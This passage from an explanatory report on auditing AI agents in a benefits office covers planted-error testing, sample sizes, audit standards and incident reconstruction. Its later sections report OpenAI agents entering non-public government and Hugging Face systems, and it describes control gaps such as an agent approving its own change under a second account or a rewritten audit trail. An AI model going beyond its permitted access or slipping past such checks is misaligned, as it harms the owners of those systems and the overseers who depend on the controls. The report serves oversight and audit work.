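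The feedback in step 3 may improve the work. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain some of the rise. The effect of a single warning may fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed, but the office should still spread its tests irregularly over the weeks, because a second test straight after the first would mostly measure the alertness the first one caused.

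One test a day for 40 working days costs eight hours of officer time in total. Suppose the officers catch 30 of the 40 errors, or 75%. The true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of tests and *z* = 1.96, a common formula for the 95% interval is:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

If officers catch 30 errors in 40 tests, the interval for their detection rate runs from about 60% to 86%, so they may be missing anywhere from one error in seven to two in five. Catching 300 in 400 would narrow the interval to between 71% and 79%, but at one test a day this would take more than a year and a half. If two officers each caught 15 errors in 20 tests, each interval would run from 53% to 89%, which is too wide for the office to rank them using such results.

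The formula also assumes that the errors are about equally hard to find. In the programming study, the share resolved ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another. An office could get almost any score by choosing the faults, so it should publish the results for each type of fault separately. It should also record what officers did after noticing an error. For example, if the right award is £110 and an officer refuses a cut to £95 but then enters £105, the officer has caught the mistake but the claimant is still underpaid.

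Real cases can be used to check the tests. The monitors already rework a fifth of the approved reductions, eight of 40 each day. If officers let 100 wrong reductions through in a year, about 20 will be in that sample, and monitors who independently miss 30% of them will find about 14. If the monitors find 40 while the officers keep scoring well on planted errors, the planted errors are probably too easy.

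## Auditing the arrangement and reconstructing incidents

An auditor tests the monitoring unit, which in turn tests the officers by planting errors and counting how many they catch. The auditor comes once or twice a year and checks the office's description of its controls against the evidence. After an incident, she also works out what happened from whatever records exist.

### Design and operation

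A control is well designed if it would stop or reveal a fault whenever people and software follow it, and it operates if they did follow it all year, including when many staff were off sick.

Nobody may approve a change they prepared. Software that enforces this rule by comparing account names can run for a year without an error and still miss an agent that prepares a change with one account and approves it with another. Testing whether that control operates would waste time, because its design is wrong. The approval page that shows the officer the payslip is well designed, but if two officers cleared 40 reductions in 20 minutes on 23 December, it did not operate that day.

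The auditor therefore tests the design first. She reads the written rule, then follows one case through the office with the staff who handle it, which auditors call a walkthrough. To test whether the design works in practice, she needs evidence from the whole period. The gateway compares fingerprints the same way every time, so she can test the comparison once for each version of the software, provided she checks that nobody changed the settings in between. The work of officers and agents varies from day to day, so she needs to test many cases of it.

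### Five tests

The auditor starts with a change in the payment system, such as the cut from £120 to £95 in case 4471, and traces it back to the claimant's message without help from the people who built the trail. If an engineer has to explain a step from memory, she records a gap. She then recalculates the award from the payslip and checks that the officer's delegation was valid on the day. She should also check some cases in which the agent changed no payment, because most of those never reach an officer.

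Next she matches the year's reductions with the approvals. Software can compare every fingerprint, so she doesn't need a sample. Suppose the payment system lists 10,000 reductions and the approval software lists 10,003 approvals, of which 9,994 match. Six reductions then have no approval, and nine approvals led to no change. The six are urgent, since people may have lost money without an official's decision. The nine may have a legitimate explanation, for instance that a claimant sent new evidence and the gateway rightly refused an outdated approval. The monitoring unit makes the same comparison every evening, so the auditor also checks what it did about each of the 15. If she is the first to find them, the evening comparison was not working.

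To find conflicting duties, the auditor matches the account lists of every system, including the gateway and the record store, with the payroll, so that all of one person's accounts appear on one line. She compares each line with the duty matrix. She also reads the history of permission changes, because someone may have held a permission for only an afternoon. She might find that a benefits officer moved to the monitoring unit in March but kept her approval rights until June. The auditor should then report that the officer could have monitored her own approvals for three months, and whether she did. The auditor runs the same search on agents' accounts and on people who can instruct an agent with wider permissions than their own.

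For the fourth test, the auditor damages several copies of a month of the audit trail. She changes a wage in one, removes a record from the middle of another and cuts the last hundred records off a third. In the hardest one, she changes a wage and then recomputes every later fingerprint, as a skilled administrator would. She gives these and an intact copy to the records team and asks which are sound. She includes the intact copy because a checking program that rejected everything would otherwise pass. The team can recognise the recomputed copy only by comparing it with a checkpoint from outside the office, so this copy tests whether anyone uses those checkpoints.

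Last, she stages a breach, with the chief executive's written consent and the help of one engineer who can end the test. A test run of the agent requests the files of invented claimants outside its case three times, which should trigger one of the monitors' fixed rules. She records when the alert appears, when a monitor opens it, when the gateway halts the agent and when the security lead hears about it. For example, the alert might appear after one minute, and the monitor might open it after 25 minutes and halt the agent five minutes later, but then call a number the security lead stopped using last year. Reading the written procedure would not have exposed the old number. A test on a Tuesday afternoon is weak evidence of how staff would respond on the Friday before Christmas, so the next audit should run the test at a more difficult time.

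### How many cases to examine

If a share *p* of cases is faulty and the auditor picks *n* at random, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She wants this to be no more than 5%, so that she has at least a 95% chance of finding one fault or more. Solving for *n* gives:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

| Share of cases that are faulty | Cases needed | Time at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
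| 10% | 29 | 6 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 12 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 60 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599 hours |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of cases, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. A town with 500 reductions a year therefore needs to sample nearly as many cases as the benefits office with 10,000, which is difficult for small towns.

If the auditor finds no faults in 59 cases, she can say that she would probably have found one if 5% or more had been faulty, but she cannot rule out faults altogether. A 5% fault rate would mean 500 wrong reductions a year, and she could easily miss rates well below that. In the office's invented figures, the approver lets through 100 wrong reductions a year, or about 1%, and at that rate a sample of 59 would contain no faults 55% of the time.

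The arithmetic also holds only if she recognises every fault she sees. If she misses one in five, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and she needs 74 cases instead of 59. She must also be able to draw from all the cases, including any payment that bypassed the gateway, so she should sample from the payment system's own list.

An agent's faults tend to cluster, because one bad instruction affects every case until someone corrects it. A fault that corrupted 60 reductions in a single morning would affect 0.6% of the year's total, and a sample of 59 would miss it about 70% of the time. The auditor can reduce this risk by sampling each version of the agent separately. If the office changed the model or its instructions three times during the year, she would have four versions to sample, and checking 59 cases from each would take her about 47 hours.

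If she finds one fault, she can no longer make the same claim about a 5% rate. To allow for one fault, she would have needed to plan for 93 cases from the start. She should not keep adding cases until the result looks acceptable, because an auditor who did this for long enough could pass almost any office. It is usually more useful to find the cause of the fault and search all 10,000 reductions for it.

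### Criteria for the audit

An auditor needs a written standard to assess the office against. The best-known one for government AI is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an accountability framework that the US audit body developed after a forum with experts from government, industry and non-profit organisations. Its four principles are governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under the monitoring principle, a system should remain reliable and relevant over time. *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, in the journal of INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, recommends the framework as a blueprint for audits and says it helps non-experts ask the right questions.

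The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom first published joint guidance on auditing machine learning in 2020. It covers each stage from project planning through data and development to daily use, as well as fairness and explainability. Auditors can apply much of it by rerunning the model on known data and measuring the errors.

Both texts predate the agents that governments now use. They help an auditor judge whether a model's outputs are accurate and who is responsible for the model. They are less useful for determining whether an agent could have paid someone without approval, because that depends more on permissions and gateways than on the model.

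NIST plans to fill part of this gap with control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed uses, including single agents and several agents working together. On 20 October 2026 NIST changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order had required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST had still not published the agent overlays. The only overlay text on the page was an outline for predictive AI from January.

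In that outline, NIST (2026) put the agent volume last in a series of five and planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. It planned to publish drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026, but the October page mentions neither draft, so 2027 looks optimistic for the agent volume.

The outline assumes that an agency has already adopted NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems. These do not include non-repudiation (AU-10), the evidence that stops an approver from denying her decision, and the outline's list of candidate controls does not add it. NIST calls the list incomplete. An agent that cuts benefits needs such evidence, though a system that predicts when machinery will fail may not, so an auditor should check for AU-10 when the volume on agents is published. Even then, NIST lets an organisation use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as it likes.

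Until then, the office's own documents are probably the most useful criteria. An auditor can check the arrangement line by line against the duty matrix, the standing rules and the retention schedule, and managers will find it hard to object to standards they wrote themselves.

### What public audits have found

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that three met all its basic requirements. The migration directorate and the national office for identity data had each outsourced an algorithm without agreeing with the supplier who was responsible for what. The police did not check their crime-prediction system for bias. These were conventional algorithms and prediction models, but an office that buys an agent can just as easily fail to agree on responsibilities with its supplier.

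The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reached a similar verdict on the country's tax office in early 2025, rating its governance of AI only partly effective. The tax office had designed data ethics assessments as a control but had not completed them for most of the models in use.

ANAO gave the same rating to Services Australia, which pays the country's benefits, in an audit of how it protects clients' privacy. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that privacy incidents rose from 3,646 in 2020–21 to 11,413 in 2024–25. The agency has to assess a possible notifiable data breach within 30 days, but between July 2019 and June 2025 it processed only 27% of confirmed breaches in the required time. It had also stopped matching data under a dedicated law and followed voluntary guidelines instead, and the auditors found no documented reason or legal advice for the change.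 It had not fully implemented what the robodebt inquiry recommended on data matching.

That audit was not about AI, and none of the three audits tested an agent's approvals or event records. They still suggest where agents will cause problems. An agency that handles three-quarters of its confirmed breaches late is unlikely to respond quickly to a breach by an agent running overnight.

### The Services Australia incident

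In June 2026 an agent OpenAI was testing internally reached non-public files behind Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal, a public website with figures on the national health insurance scheme. The agent belonged to an outside company, so its actions never passed through a government gateway or approver. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which the minister for government services tabled in parliament on 23 November.

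| Australian date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent, which had a task about medical spending, retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address that the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in its daily check | 84 |
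| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness, informs the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one extra day before the email because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent gained access. Anyone who combines logs from two organisations has to convert the timestamps to one time zone first, or events may end up in the wrong order.

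Government systems missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

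On 18 September, three months after the access, Services Australia staff were reading the agency's logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. The agency had kept records long enough to investigate, but nobody had acted on them in June. An auditor's planted breach should expose this weakness in monitoring.

The contents of the logs are less clear. OpenAI's email said that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. Albanese said the agency had also reported that the agent wrote files to an internal server, though Tom's Hardware notes that this was still under investigation. The two accounts are consistent, but they are independent evidence only if the agency found the files in its own records rather than learning of them from the email.

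A briefing for the minister on 18 September said there was "currently no evidence" of access to patient records, personal information, credentials or data. OpenAI had already written that its agent read internal files, so the statement is accurate only if those files don't count as data. An auditor would also ask whether the logs could have contained such evidence. If a server logs each request but not which files were opened, its logs may look the same whether or not someone read a patient's record. OpenAI's review also found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, and the portal normally offers only aggregate figures, which makes serious harm less likely.

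When the government announced the incident, it knew of three other sites that the agents may have visited, and the deputy prime minister described those visits as "entirely normal" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites. An early incident report should therefore be dated and list the systems that nobody has checked yet.

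Both sides lost time. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after documenting the incident before sending the email. Kwon told the hearing that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. The email then sat unread for more than 35 hours in an inbox that also attracts hoaxes. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact, and nine days passed after the email before the prime minister's office was first notified. The rating may be fair for the harm to patients, but it is a poor guide to who needs to know that an outside agent has entered a government system.

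The benefits office's auditor should add a sixth test, in which an unknown sender emails late on a Friday to report a fault, and measure how long the email takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the agent. Contract terms would not have helped Services Australia, because they bind only a body's own suppliers. The Australian government was considering a legal duty to report such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

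### Reconstructing an incident from the operator's records

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI later published a report on its investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives OpenAI's dates. Activity leading up to the attack began in May. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

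The alert came 11 days after the main attack began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents by the next day, probably because it held their records. Hugging Face could study the effects on its own systems, but its logs alone might not have shown whose agents were responsible. The published dates come from OpenAI's account of its own failure, so an outside auditor would want to see the records behind them.

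The company that runs an agent holds the agent's instructions, outputs and messages, while the organisation whose systems it enters holds the record of what changed on its servers. Services Australia had its own records, OpenAI's description of what the company held, and an offer of supporting evidence. McMullen wants a record, signed at each step, that an auditor can verify without relying on the agent or its supplier. Such a record would help a government that runs its own agents, but the victim of an outside agent would still need the operator to hand it over.

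OpenAI has since searched its older records for similar incidents. In the week before the Australian hearing, it said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with the help of its own models, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. Anthropic said it had examined "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no breaches of Australian government websites, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. No outsider can repeat searches of this size, but an auditor could test them by hiding known incidents among the records and counting how many the search finds.

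Monitoring agents while they work finds incidents sooner than searching for them afterwards. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to warn New South Wales of a new incident within 48 hours.

If the benefits office's agent disclosed a file to a stranger, the auditor could reconstruct the incident as follows:

1. Put a hold on the records and copy them before anyone repairs the system.
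2. Convert all the times to one clock.
3. Build a timeline from the office's own records before reading the supplier's account, which might otherwise determine where she looks.
4. Match the two accounts entry by entry. An action that appears only in the supplier's account suggests a gap in the office's logging, and one that appears only in the office's records suggests that the supplier's account is incomplete.
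5. For each reassuring conclusion, name the record that would have contradicted it. If the office never kept such a record, the report should say "unknown".

### Who audits, and who receives the report

The auditor cannot do this work if she has approved reductions, monitored the agent or advised on its settings, because she would be judging her own decisions. The office might require anyone who leaves the benefits division or the monitoring unit to wait two years before auditing it. The auditor also needs independent evidence, so she should draw her own sample instead of reusing the cases the monitors reworked, and take the data directly from each system. If she uses software to read the cases, it should not be the monitors' tool or another copy of the agent's model.

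Internal auditors can run the five tests every year and report to the board. They know the office well, but the board also employs the chief executive and may prefer to keep a bad result quiet. A national audit office has no such incentive and can compare several agencies. When a central government unit does the monitoring, as with the UAE's control tower, only an auditor who answers to parliament is outside the chain of command of everyone being audited.

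Such an auditor can often see documents that the public cannot. Of 18 freedom-of-information requests for Services Australia's privacy assessments since 2020, only one succeeded, and the agency refused 14 citing legal privilege. ANAO examined a selection of these assessments and could tell parliament that none had included public consultation. Members of parliament can also request records. The minister tabled the emails about the Medicare portal because Senator Fatima Payman had requested them.

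A town's councillors will rarely read a technical report, so the auditor should open with results they can use, such as "we examined 59 benefit cuts and found two without a valid approval". She can put the manager's reply, a named person and a date next to each finding. Details that would help an attacker belong in a confidential annex, but the auditor should disclose in the public version that the annex exists and how serious its findings are.

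The council also has to follow up after an audit. Services Australia agreed to four of ANAO's recommendations but accepted a fifth, on managing privacy risk, only "in principle", promising to "explore opportunities" for improvement. A promise like that gives the next auditor almost nothing to test. The council could require the office to name the control it will introduce and its start date, then have the auditor check a sample of cases from after that date.
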